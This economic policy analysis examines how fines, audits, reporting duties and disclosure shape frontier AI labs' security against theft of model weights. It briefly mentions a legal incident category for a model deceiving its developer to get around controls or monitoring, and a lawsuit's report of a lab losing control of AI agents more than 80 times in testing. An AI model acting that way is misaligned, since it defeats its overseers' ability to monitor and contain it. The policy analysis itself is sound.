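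A fine only for labs that fall short of a security standard can be smaller than a fine for every breach, because a lab can avoid it entirely by meeting the standard. When every breach is fined, extra care only makes the fine less likely. Shavell (1986) shows that, for this reason, parties with limited assets sometimes take proper care under a negligence rule when they would not under strict liability. A lab with $50 billion in assets would meet the standard to avoid a $40.5 billion fine. If it instead faced a $180 billion fine for every detected breach, it would treat the fine as $50 billion, the most it could lose, and spend only $108 million on security.

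If a penalty depends on how careful the lab was, somebody has to find that out, and penalties for breaches were supposed to make this unnecessary. An investigator may start work more than a year after the intrusion and find that the lab has deleted the relevant logs. Spending records survive, but they do not show whether anybody read the alerts. An investigator who already knows how the intruder got in may also conclude too readily that the lab should have guarded that spot.

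Investigators' mistakes raise the fine needed to make a lab comply. If they condemn 20% of careful labs and clear 20% of careless ones, the fine needed for the example lab rises from $40.5 billion to about $59 billion.

### What the law allows

No regulator is likely to have the power to impose fines of this size. The European Union's AI Act limits fines on providers of general-purpose AI models to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaking the Act's rules, so a security breach would not automatically lead to one. Even if it did, the maximum fine for the example lab would be $2.1 billion, assuming an annual turnover of $70 billion.

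With q at 0.1, this fine would raise the lab's spending from $53 million to about $56 million and lower its yearly chance of a breach from 3.2% to 3.0%. Poor detection is only part of the reason the effect is small. Even if every breach led to the maximum fine, the lab would spend only $81 million.

Capping fines at a share of turnover also departs from Becker's principle that a fine should depend on the harm and the cost of catching offenders, not on the offender's wealth. The cap makes fines easier to pay, but a small company with a dangerous model then faces a low maximum fine.

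The table compares the penalties, with q at 0.1 throughout.

| Penalty after a detected breach | Lab's spending | Yearly breach chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | $53 million | 3.2% |
| $2.1 billion | $56 million | 3.0% |
| $18 billion, equal to the external loss | $77 million | 2.3% |
| $180 billion, but the lab can pay only $20 billion | $79 million | 2.2% |
| Just over $40.5 billion, only if the lab fell short of the standard | $190 million | 1.0% |
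| $180 billion, paid in full | $190 million | 1.0% |

### How little a clean record proves

If breaches are too rare to punish effectively, a regulator might look instead at how long a lab has gone without one. We can see how much this would reveal by comparing two versions of the example lab. The careful version spends $190 million and has a 1% yearly chance of a breach, while the careless version spends $53 million and has a 3.2% chance.

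A careful lab has a 95.1% chance of going five years without a breach, and a careless lab has an 85.2% chance. A clean record is therefore about 1.12 times as likely if the lab is careful as if it is careless (the likelihood ratio). A regulator who initially put the chance that the lab was careful at 50% should raise it to 53% after five clean years.

This assumes that every breach is discovered. If only one in ten is, the probabilities of a clean record are 99.5% and 98.4%. Their ratio is 1.01, so the regulator should raise its estimate from 50% to 50.3%.

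A ratio of 20 would be reasonably convincing, since it would raise a regulator's confidence from 50% to about 95%. Reaching it takes about 136 lab-years (one lab observed for one year) without a breach if every breach is visible, and about 1,400 if only one in ten is. With five identical labs, the regulator would have to wait 27 years if every breach is visible and nearly 280 if one in ten is, and the labs would have to keep the same practices throughout.

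Even extreme neglect is hard to spot this way. If the example lab spent nothing extra on security, its chance of a breach would be 20% a year, yet a careful lab would be only 2.9 times as likely to go five years without a breach. If only one breach in ten were visible, a careful lab would be only 1.1 times as likely to go five years without a visible breach.

A detected breach is stronger evidence, because it is about 3.2 times as probable at a careless lab as at a careful one. It would lower the regulator's estimate of the probability that the lab is careful from 50% to 24%. But when q is 0.1, a careless lab has a detected breach only about once in 316 years, so careful and careless labs look the same in almost every year. The fines have to be so large for the same reason, since the whole incentive depends on an event that the lab will probably never experience.

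### Using more than the outcome

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, showed that a principal should use a signal besides the outcome, even an inaccurate one, if it gives information about the agent's effort that the outcome does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb formulate it in terms of the likelihood ratio, with a signal having positive value if and only if it affects that ratio.

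Suppose a careful lab would pass a review of its access logs 90% of the time and a careless lab 30% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the lab being careful. This evidence is crude, but it is as strong as 50 years without a breach, or about 500 years without a known breach if only one breach in ten is detected.

The principle also implies that a fine should ignore the amount of damage when it gives no information about the lab's effort beyond the theft itself. This holds if security affects only whether a thief gets the weights, and the thief alone decides what to do with them. A fine that rose with the damage would then add risk for the lab without giving it a stronger incentive to take care than a fixed fine for the theft. If the lab can limit the damage by responding quickly, the amount of damage does give information about its effort, and the fine should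 take it into account.

What happened at other labs can also help a regulator judge a breach. If intruders get into several labs in the same week through the same flaw in a supplier's software, a breach at any one of them is weaker evidence of carelessness.

These conclusions have limits. Holmstrom assumes a risk-averse agent, since a principal can avoid moral hazard altogether if the agent is risk-neutral and bears the full consequences. A large company may be nearly risk-neutral about modest sums, but it cannot bear the full consequences of a catastrophe, so a regulator still has reason to look for other evidence. In practice, if a breach already costs a lab everything it has, the regulator cannot punish it further for bad logs. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, also found that whether a variable belongs in a contract depends on the severity of the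 control problem as well as on how informative the variable is.

Evidence of effort is most useful when a regulator can act on it before any breach. Meeting the $190 million standard would cost the example lab a net $94 million a year. If the regulator could fine the lab $2.1 billion for falling short of the standard, the lab would comply as long as its chance of getting caught each year was above about 4.5%. The same fine has almost no effect if it applies only after a breach is detected.

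### Charging for near misses

A court or regulator could also penalise near misses, meaning smaller breaches that might have led to the theft of the weights. Near misses happen more often than thefts, and labs can more easily afford the fines. Suppose the example lab has ten near misses for every theft, and the authorities detect half of the near misses. A fine of $3.6 billion for each detected near miss would have the same effect as a fine of $180 billion for each detected theft. Even a fine of $2.1 billion would raise the lab's spending to $148 million. Records would also be more informative, since 28 lab-years without a detected near miss would give a likelihood ratio of 20.

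This looks like the most promising way to strengthen penalties, but it works only if the measures that prevent near misses also prevent thefts. A lab might reduce near misses by blocking common criminals but remain just as vulnerable to an employee paid by a foreign state.

Under such a scheme, somebody also has to judge how close an incident came to causing serious harm. One could call the start-up Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic a narrow escape or a sign that the important defences worked, and billions of dollars would depend on that judgement.

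Finally, a lab that expects a fine for whatever it finds has less reason to look for near misses, and the authorities would rely heavily on labs to discover them. In 52% of the cases that Kutscher describes, the victim organisation was the first to find evidence of the intrusion.

### Compulsory insurance

The law could require labs that could not pay for the harm from a breach to carry insurance. But unless an insurer inspects a lab, it cannot see the lab's security effort any better than a regulator can. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful when insurers can observe their care and adjust premiums to match. When insurers cannot, it generally makes people less careful, and requiring a minimum level of assets may be better. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most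 about $20 billion and notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts. An insurer might well argue that this exclusion covers theft by a foreign state.

### Reputation

A lab whose weights are stolen may also lose customers and investors, and no law caps that loss. To replace the $180 billion fine, a detected theft would have to cost the example lab $180 billion in business and goodwill, on top of the $2 billion it already expects to lose. Reputational damage, like a fine, depends on the theft being detected. It also depends on how much customers fear for themselves, which may have little to do with the harm to everyone else.

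Part of the damage from a breach would fall on other labs. Trout compares a possible AI disaster with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which brought a public and regulatory backlash against the whole American nuclear industry. Each lab would therefore prefer to leave protecting the industry's reputation to the others. If a detected theft from the example lab cost the AI industry $180 billion, but the lab bore only a quarter of this, it would spend $104 million on security.

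Nuclear operators responded to this problem by setting up a body to inspect one another's plants, having concluded that they were "hostages of each other". Trout regards this as unusually effective self-regulation. But the operators acted after a very public accident, whereas the theft of a model might remain secret for years.

### Making managers pay

A company's managers may leave before the consequences of their decisions arrive. Trout notes that managers who stay only a few years and answer to investors every quarter have little reason to focus on very rare accidents. Personal liability would give them a reason, and it could include prison, which Shavell suggests may deter people with too little money to fear a fine, though it is expensive for society.

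This remedy is also weaker because detected breaches are rare. With q at 0.1, a manager who spends four years at a careless version of the example lab has about a 1.3% chance of a detected breach, compared with 0.4% at a careful version. If better security slowed the lab and cost the manager $1 million in bonuses over those years, the penalty for a breach would have to be as bad as losing $116 million to make up for it. And if half of all labs were careful, about one in four penalized managers would have run a careful lab.

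Few people would take a job on those terms, because a manager cannot spread such a risk the way a large company can. Holmstrom's assumption of a risk-averse agent therefore fits managers well, and evidence of what they did is especially valuable. Reuters reported that OpenAI staff took security worries to the board. If they put those worries in writing, some of this evidence may already exist. A written warning and the reply to it would be evidence of how much care a manager took, even if no breach followed.

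## How penalties change what labs look for and report

The calculations so far treated q, the chance that the authorities notice, trace and penalise a breach, as fixed. In practice a lab has a good deal of control over q, because it decides how hard to look for intruders, how long to keep its logs, and whether to tell anyone what it finds. A fine for breaches gives the lab a reason not to discover them, so raising the fine may lower q.

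### Liability for what a firm's own monitoring finds

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) described this problem for companies whose employees break the law. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) restates it with an example. If a firm does not monitor its staff, five employees commit an offence and the authorities detect one offence in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine, F. If it does monitor, only three employees offend, but the authorities detect half of the offences, so the firm expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring prevents two offences but leaves the firm worse off, by an amount that grows with F.

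A firm cannot count on keeping its findings secret, because the government can demand its records and employees may talk. Arlen and Kraakman mention the securities firm Princeton Newport, whose trading records and taped phone calls gave the government evidence against it.

In a second version of the example, monitoring works better. It cuts the offences from five to two and raises the detection rate only to one in three, so the firm's expected fines fall from F to two-thirds of F. A large enough fine will now make the firm monitor. If each offence does harm h, the fine that gives the right incentive for ordinary prevention is h divided by one-third, or 3h. At that level monitoring saves the firm only h, although the three offences it prevents would have done 3h of harm. The fine would have to be 9h for monitoring to save the firm 3h, and a fine that high would make the firm spend too much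 on ordinary prevention.

Arlen and Kraakman write about dishonest employees, whom monitoring can deter. Monitoring probably won't deter a foreign intelligence service, but it may stop a theft partway, which has a similar effect on the calculation. Suppose the example lab faces the $18 billion charge, with q at 0.1, and spends $77 million on security. Somebody offers it monitoring software that would stop half of all thefts before the weights leave the building. The software would also raise, from 10% to 50%, the chance that each remaining theft leads to a penalty.

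Society would gain about $229 million a year from the software. The lab would lose about $39 million a year even if the software were free, because it would suffer half as many thefts but be five times as likely to pay for each one. With no penalty, the lab would gain about $32 million a year and might well buy the software.

Only a large fine makes the effect this bad. In the example, free monitoring software is no longer worth having once the fine exceeds about $6.7 billion. With the $2.1 billion maximum that European law would allow, the lab would still gain about $21 million a year from the software. Realistic fines therefore probably weaken a lab's interest in monitoring without eliminating it.

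Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to make monitoring a duty. A firm pays a high penalty for any discovered offence if it failed in that duty, and a lower one if it monitored properly. The lower penalty should still equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that the firm has a reason to prevent offences as well as look for them. This would be $36 billion for the example lab with its new software.

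This only works if a court can recognise proper monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to judge equipment, such as cameras and tape recorders, much better than human effort. That is a serious limitation for labs, where the question is often whether anybody read the alerts.

A duty to monitor also helps deter insiders. Brokers often cannot tell whether their firm is recording a call or whether anyone will listen to the tape. They have some reason to doubt that anyone will, because listening is expensive and may expose the firm to liability. If the law penalises the firm for not listening, brokers have more reason to believe that it does. The same should hold for a lab employee who has been offered money for the lab's weights.

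### Spending to avoid detection

A firm can lower q cheaply by failing to look, or it can spend money to lower it, for instance by hiring lawyers to keep an investigation's findings confidential. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) adds this second option to the theory of fines and finds that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. Heavier fines lead offenders to put more effort into avoiding them, and that effort is a cost to society. This weakens Becker's case for very heavy fines, which rested on fines costing society almost nothing.

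The example lab's temptation to lower q grows with the fine. Halving q from 0.1 to 0.05 would be worth $22 million a year to the lab if the fine were $18 billion, and $103 million a year if it were $180 billion. If the lab succeeded in the second case, it would also cut its security spending from $190 million to $138 million, so the heavier fine would have led to weaker security as well as wasted effort.

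European privacy law requires organisations to report many breaches of personal data. Nieuwesteeg and Faure (2018), in *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the EU Data Breach Notification Obligation*, warn that a high fine for not reporting can give an organisation an incentive not to detect its breaches. A high fine can also lead to over-reporting, since an organisation that doesn't know exactly which breaches count may report trivial ones to be safe.

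### A model of the duty to report

If labs know more about their breaches than anyone else, a regulator could order them to share what they know. Laube and Böhme (2016) use a principal-agent model to analyse this kind of order in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*.

The model has two identical firms. Each chooses its preventive spending x, which gives it a breach probability of 20^(−x), not counting breaches that spread from the other firm. The unit of money is the direct cost of one breach. Each firm also has a detector that misses 20% of breaches and never raises a false alarm. Laube and Böhme take the 20% from a 1999 test of intrusion detection systems and call it optimistic.

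A firm that finds a breach then decides whether to report it. Reporting costs the firm q2, the disclosure cost, which covers paperwork and the damage to its reputation if the news gets out. In return the authority can warn the other firm, which makes breaches less likely to spread. If a firm reports nothing, the regulator audits it with probability a. An audit finds any breach that has occurred, and the firm then pays the disclosure cost after all, plus a sanction S. (This S has nothing to do with the breach probability function in the Gordon-Loeb model, and q2 is a sum of money, unlike the detection probability q.)

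The firm's decision comes down to two numbers. Reporting costs q2 for certain. Concealment costs q2 + S if an audit follows and nothing otherwise, which is a(q2 + S) on average. The firm has already suffered the breach itself, so that cost does not affect the choice. A risk-neutral firm reports if q2 is no larger than a(q2 + S), and the lowest audit probability that achieves this is

a = q2 / (q2 + S)

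Without audits a is zero, so no sanction of any size will make a firm report if reporting costs it anything.

Suppose disclosure costs the example lab $500 million. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while the European maximum for this lab is $2.1 billion. The table shows how high the lab's yearly chance of being audited would have to be if audits find every breach and if they find half.

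| Sanction for concealment | Audits find every breach | Audits find half |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.8% | Impossible |
| $100 million | 83% | Impossible |
| $500 million | 50% | 100% |
| $2.1 billion | 19% | 38% |
| $10 billion | 4.8% | 9.5% |

A penalty of $1 million is close to useless here because, even with annual audits, the lab would still be better off concealing breaches unless the audits found practically all of them. The $2.1 billion sanction looks much better, but it also fails if audits find fewer than 19% of breaches, which could easily happen when intruders know how to hide from the lab's own staff.

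The disclosure cost is the most doubtful figure. Laube and Böhme cite work by Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, who found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. If the example lab were worth $500 billion, 2.1% would be $10.5 billion, and the audit probability needed with a $2.1 billion sanction would rise from 19% to 83%. But a confidential report to an authority should cost much less than a public announcement, as long as nobody leaks it.

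Employees and outsiders can also expose a concealed breach, even without an audit. Nieuwesteeg and Faure cite an estimate by the telecoms company Verizon that outsiders discover 27% of the data breaches that become public, and they suggest compensating whistleblowers for any losses from coming forward. If there were a 10% chance that an employee would expose a concealed breach at the example lab, the audit probability needed with a $2.1 billion sanction would fall from 19% to about 10%. Protecting one or two people who know about the breach may be cheaper than doubling the number of audits.

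### Concealment and ignorance look the same

The central difficulty in Laube and Böhme's analysis is that an audit reveals an unreported breach but not whether the firm knew about it, so the regulator fines both firms that hid a breach and firms that missed one. If the threat of audits leads every firm to report what it finds, the only unreported breaches are those that firms failed to notice, and every firm the regulator fines is innocent of concealment.

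When some labs conceal breaches and others report them, the share of unreported breaches that the lab didn't know about depends on how many its detectors miss. If half of all labs conceal every breach they detect, the other half report every one, and detectors miss 20% of breaches, then labs were unaware of a third of the unreported breaches that auditors uncover. If detectors miss 80%, as they might when the attacker is a capable state, that share rises to eight in nine.

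If a regulator excused labs that didn't know about an intrusion, every lab would claim ignorance, and the easiest way to make that claim true is not to look. Investigators can sometimes use internal messages to establish whether a lab knew, for instance if an engineer described the intrusion to a manager. After the first such case, labs would put less in writing.

The one benefit of fining firms for breaches they missed is that it gives them a reason to improve their detectors. This benefit disappears if the regulator audits at the lowest rate that makes firms honest. At that rate, a missed breach costs the firm a(q2 + S) on average, which equals q2, the cost of reporting it, so the firm gains nothing by finding more breaches, though it will still report those it finds.

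More frequent audits give the example lab some reason to look for breaches, though not necessarily much. Suppose auditors visit every year, find half of all breaches, and can impose the $2.1 billion sanction. A missed breach would cost the lab $1.3 billion on average, against $500 million for a reported one. Cutting the share of breaches it misses from 20% to 10% would still be worth only about $2 million a year, because breaches are rare. A regulator who wants labs to look for intruders would probably do better to require it directly.

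The duty also affects prevention. At the lowest effective audit rate, an honest lab acts as though each breach cost it an extra $500 million, whether or not it notices the breach. The example lab would raise its security spending from $53 million to $61 million, cutting its yearly chance of a breach from 3.2% to 2.8%. This is slightly better than a $2.1 billion fine for detected breaches with q at 0.1, which raised spending to $56 million, but both spending levels are far below $190 million.

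### When a reporting duty lowers social cost

Laube and Böhme find that enforced reporting reduces the total cost to the firms when

- breaches spread easily from one firm to another,
- disclosure costs are low,
- the authority is good at turning reports into useful warnings, and
- detectors miss few breaches.

If breaches spread very easily between two firms, neither may spend anything on security without audits, since each expects to be breached through the other anyway. Audits can make a large difference in this case. If breaches seldom spread, very frequent audits can push prevention above what is best for the two firms together.

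They doubt that real reporting laws meet these conditions, partly because of the number of audits required. If the sanction equals the disclosure cost, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so a law covering them all would require more than 40,000 audits per period.

Nieuwesteeg and Faure reach a similar conclusion for the Netherlands. They assume that audits find half of the violations at the organisations audited, so to catch 10% of all violations, the Dutch privacy regulator would have to audit 20% of about 132,000 organisations. At 20 audits per employee per year, this would take 1,320 people and cost about €132 million. The regulator had 72.5 full-time posts in 2017. Nieuwesteeg and Faure estimate that if a quarter of those staff did only audits, the chance of detection would be about 0.27%. But that figure is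 the share of organisations audited, so under their assumption the chance of detection should be about half as large.

For frontier labs this objection mostly disappears. With five labs and an audit probability of 19%, the regulator needs about one audit a year, or two if audits find half of all breaches. The difficulty is the quality of each audit, because the ten working days that Nieuwesteeg and Faure allow would be too short to examine much of a large lab that doesn't already suspect a breach.

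The model's measure of social cost also needs adjusting for labs. It adds up what the two firms pay, including fines, although a fine is a loss to the firm and not to society. It leaves out the cost of audits and, more importantly, harm to everybody else, which is nine-tenths of the total in the example. A report that a state has copied a model's weights might help hospitals and power companies prepare for attacks. If the disclosure cost is $500 million and the external loss is $18 billion, the report is worth making as long as it reduces that loss by more than 2.8%. Because this threshold is low, the case for reporting duties is considerably stronger for labs than for the average German firm. This assumes that the authority can act on the warning, and Laube and Böhme note that there is little evidence for this even with ordinary breaches.

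### Prevention or detection

The 2016 model takes the detector as given. In the companion model from Laube and Böhme's 2015 paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, each firm divides its budget between production, prevention and detection. A detected breach costs the firm about 1% of its budget, or 2% if it has to report the breach, while an undetected breach costs 50%. The regulator audits every firm. Reports, together with the security practices that firms must also share, let the authority make each firm's spending more effective.

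Without a duty to share, the firms in the example spend 15.1% of their budgets on detection and 1.3% on prevention. When the duty is enforced and the sanction is low, they spend around 15% on prevention and less than 1% on detection. Finding a breach is less attractive when it leads to a costly report, so firms prefer to prevent breaches.

A higher sanction raises spending on detection again, because an audit will expose whatever the firm has missed, but it has no effect on prevention. Laube and Böhme conclude that under enforced sharing, firms always spend more on detection and less on prevention than would maximise their joint profit. They add that high sanctions can lead firms to put detection first. In their own example, however, their formulas imply that detection overtakes prevention only when the sanction reaches about 68% of a firm's budget.

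The same formulas also imply that firms find a much smaller share of their breaches under the duty, which should worry a regulator more. With no duty, a firm has a 93% chance of a breach in each period and finds 56% of its breaches. With the duty and a sanction of 1% of the budget, the chance of a breach falls to 42%, which is good for society, but the firm finds only about 5% of its breaches. The authority would therefore hear of about one breach per firm every 46 periods. The model still assumes that the authority's advice is as useful as before.

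These percentages depend heavily on invented figures for how productive each kind of spending is, and Laube and Böhme admit that such figures are notoriously hard to set. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. If a reported breach costs a firm more than an unreported one, the duty to report gives the firm less reason to look for breaches, and sanctions for missed breaches have to offset that.

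### What companies withhold

Some evidence suggests that companies hide their worse breaches. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell about 0.7% in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for the withheld ones. They infer that managers withhold the more severe attacks, and estimate that managers disclose once investors think there is a 40% chance that an attack has happened.

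Part of the larger fall may be punishment for the concealment itself, in which case the withheld attacks were somewhat less severe than the figures suggest. The sample also necessarily omits attacks that nobody discovered, which could well include the worst ones. Either way, a regulator who judged labs by the breaches they announce would be relying on a selection the labs had made.

### Discounts for labs that come forward

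Fining a lab for a breach weakens its incentive to report the breach. In the example, an audit probability of 19% was enough to make the lab report, because a reported breach carried no fine. If the lab also had to pay $2.1 billion for the breach itself, reporting would cost it $2.6 billion, and concealment would cost it $4.7 billion if auditors found out. The audit probability needed to make the lab report would then be 55%, or 90% if the charge for the breach were $18 billion.

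A natural remedy is to reduce the penalty for breaches that a lab reports. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of such schemes. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people bear a penalty that is certain instead of risking a much larger one.

The discount need not weaken deterrence. If the lab faces a fine of $180 billion with a 10% chance of detection, it expects to pay $18 billion per breach. The regulator can offer to accept slightly less than $18 billion if the lab reports the breach. The lab then expects to pay about the same as before, so it has about as much reason to prevent breaches, and the regulator learns of the ones the lab finds.

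The exact discount depends on the disclosure cost. A lab that reports pays the reduced fine R and the disclosure cost q2, while a lab that conceals the breach has probability a of paying the full fine F and the disclosure cost. The largest R that still makes the lab report is aF − (1 − a)q2. If F is $180 billion and a is 0.1, this is about $17.6 billion.

With a fine of $2.1 billion and the same a, it is minus $240 million, so forgiving the whole fine would not be enough and the regulator would have to pay the lab to come forward. Paying is rarely a good idea, since a firm that earns money by reporting offences has less reason to prevent them, and Arlen and Kraakman warn that it might even encourage some. Discounts can therefore add to the effect of a serious threat of detection, but they can't replace it.

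Penalty discounts for reporting do nothing about breaches that the lab has missed. They could even reward a careless lab that happens to find an obvious intrusion over a careful lab that misses a subtle one. For this reason, Arlen and Kraakman would tie part of the discount to monitoring. By the 1990s, American authorities already had schemes that rewarded monitoring and schemes that rewarded reporting. Federal sentencing guidelines from 1991 reduced penalties for companies with compliance programmes, and the Environmental Protection Agency said it would generally not seek criminal charges against companies that reported and corrected their violations. Arlen and Kraakman thought that the sentencing guidelines, and state laws that kept environmental audits confidential, still gave firms poor incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

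### What the law requires labs to report

A duty to report is only as good as its definition of a reportable breach. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines four kinds of incident:

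- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

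Stealing the weights is therefore not a reportable incident if nobody is hurt. If somebody uses the stolen model to kill people a year later and the lab learns of the connection, the theft becomes reportable, but by then the report has lost most of its value as a warning.

SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, which should lower the disclosure cost. But even if confidentiality cut the example lab's disclosure cost from $500 million to $50 million, a $1 million penalty would still require an audit probability of 98%.

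The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. It defines these incidents by their consequences, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Silent theft of model weights does not clearly fit this definition, though a lawyer might argue that losing control of a model worth billions is serious harm to property. The code of practice that accompanies the Act explicitly lists the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and gives signatories five days to make a first report after they become aware of a breach.

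European privacy law, which Nieuwesteeg and Faure examine, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but applies only to personal data.

| Rule | Deadline for first report | Theft of weights without injury |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Not reportable |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Reportable by signatories |
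| EU privacy law | 72 hours where feasible | Only if the breach also exposes personal data |

All four depend on what the developer knows, so a lab that does not detect a theft has nothing to report. They also let the developer judge first whether an incident qualifies. The word "serious" gives it some discretion, and a requirement that injury "result" from the theft gives it much more.

The two OpenAI incidents of 2026 give some idea of how news of a security failure reaches the public, although neither was a theft from a lab. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose one of them, more than four times the 15 days that SB 53 allows, but the legal deadline runs from discovery and applies to a report to the state, not to the public. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the other, the Hugging Face intrusion, much sooner.

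One reason for the difference may be that Hugging Face also knew about the intrusion. It had its own systems to monitor and customers to inform, so OpenAI could not have kept the intrusion secret for long. If somebody quietly copies a lab's weights, no other company has affected systems to monitor or customers to inform.

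## What disclosure and silence reveal

Even when nothing has gone wrong, labs publish information about their security in safety frameworks, blog posts, and system cards, which are the reports on tests and safeguards that accompany new models. If outsiders could tell from these publications which labs are careful, customers and investors could reward those labs, and a regulator would have less to find out for itself. Outsiders might also learn something about a lab from how little it publishes.

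### Why silence can give a lab away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who knows a product's quality may be unable to hide it by saying nothing. Their argument requires that the seller can prove that quality at no cost, and that buyers know the seller has the proof.

Suppose five labs deserve security scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each lab can prove its own score for free. Outsiders know the five scores but not which lab has which, and every lab wants them to think as highly of it as possible.

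If all five labs say nothing, outsiders assume each has the average score of 3. The labs scoring 4 and 5 can do better by publishing their scores. Outsiders then know that the silent labs average 2, so the lab scoring 3 publishes as well. This lowers the average of the remaining two to 1.5, so the lab scoring 2 also publishes. The lab scoring 1 gains nothing by publishing, but outsiders can now infer its score from its silence.

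Economists call this process unravelling. It would suit a regulator, since the labs would reveal their own quality without inspections or fines. It would also reward effort, because if a lab raised its security by one point, everyone's estimate of its security would rise by one point.

### Labs without evidence

A lab may be silent because it has no proof to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, found that silence can persist when others can't be sure the seller has proof.

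Suppose a lab's score is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The lab has a 50% chance of having evidence of its score, and it cannot prove that it has none. Half of the time, it is silent because it lacks evidence, and its average score is 3. Another 20% of the time, it has evidence of a score of 1 or 2 and withholds it, and its average score is 1.5. Outsiders should therefore estimate a silent lab's score at (0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7, or about 2.6. A lab with evidence does better to publish a score of 3 or higher and withhold a lower one.

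The reward for effort also shrinks, leaving the labs that most need to improve with the least reason to do so. A lab that improves from 1 to 2 gains nothing, because it stays silent either way. Improving from 2 to 3 gains a lab only about 0.2 of a point on average, and improving from 3 to 4 gains it half a point.

Labs often lack evidence about their own security. A lab that has never paid anyone to attack its systems doesn't know how well they would withstand an attack. But a lab can also avoid collecting evidence that might embarrass it, much as it can avoid looking for intruders.

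A regulator could respond by requiring labs to gather evidence. In the example, the lab scoring 2 starts to publish once labs have evidence more than five-sixths of the time. If they have it 90% of the time, outsiders should estimate a silent lab's score at about 1.7. A duty to run tests may therefore increase disclosure substantially, even if publishing the results remains voluntary.

### Details that help attackers

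A lab with excellent security may also prefer to keep quiet, because proving that its monitoring would catch an intruder might require publishing what it monitors. An intruder could then look for gaps.

Suppose everyone has evidence again, but publishing it leaves a lab worse off by the equivalent of 2.5 points. Even the lab scoring 5 would end up with 2.5 by publishing and 3 by staying silent, so no lab publishes and outsiders learn nothing.

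Labs with weak security can also claim that they withhold details to avoid helping attackers, but this excuse is more plausible for some details than for others. A firewall's configuration is useful to an attacker, while the date of the last outside test and the share of its findings that the lab has fixed are much less useful, so a lab that withholds those probably has another reason. A lab could also show the sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, which avoids most of the risk as long as the regulator can protect its own files.

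### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if outsiders cannot verify it and the speaker loses nothing by making it. A lab scoring 1 can claim to be excellent as easily as a lab scoring 5. If both do, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, so outsiders should ignore it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can carry some information when the speaker's and listener's interests partly align. Labs and regulators both want to keep foreign spies out, so a regulator has good reason to believe a lab that warns of a new method of attack. The regulator has less reason to believe the lab's account of its own diligence.

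Some of the labs' claims about security describe inputs that an outsider could verify. In August 2026 Anthropic said that about 150 of its product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. An auditor could confirm the number from staff records, but would also need to find out how many of the 150 worked on security rather than reliability or privacy, and how long they stayed. It would still be unclear whether the former product engineers were good at stopping intruders.

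OpenAI has similarly claimed that it paused some internal work on its Astra model until it could strengthen its security controls, and that better safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Computing logs could confirm the pause. How much the safeguards delayed research is harder to check, since that depends on how fast the research would otherwise have gone.

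Results that outsiders could verify are scarcer. One example is Anthropic's account of how quickly it noticed and stopped Cathedral's intrusion. Outsiders could check that account against the timestamps in the logs, but the timestamps would not show how Anthropic would have handled an intruder who wanted to stay hidden.

OpenAI disclosed a less flattering result, but to an investigator. California Attorney General Rob Bonta writes in his November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, that the company had recently admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. These were failures to contain models, not thefts of weights. Still, outsiders can learn more from a count of failures than from a description of safeguards, provided they also know how hard the lab looked.

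Much of what else the labs disclose is assurance. Anthropic claims to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights, but the phrase has no agreed meaning that a tester could apply. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, mentions a "layered safety stack" against misuse of the model's hacking ability. A reader learns that there are several safeguards, but not how often they fail. Google DeepMind recommends more specific security levels, but a lab can publish a recommended level without having reached it.

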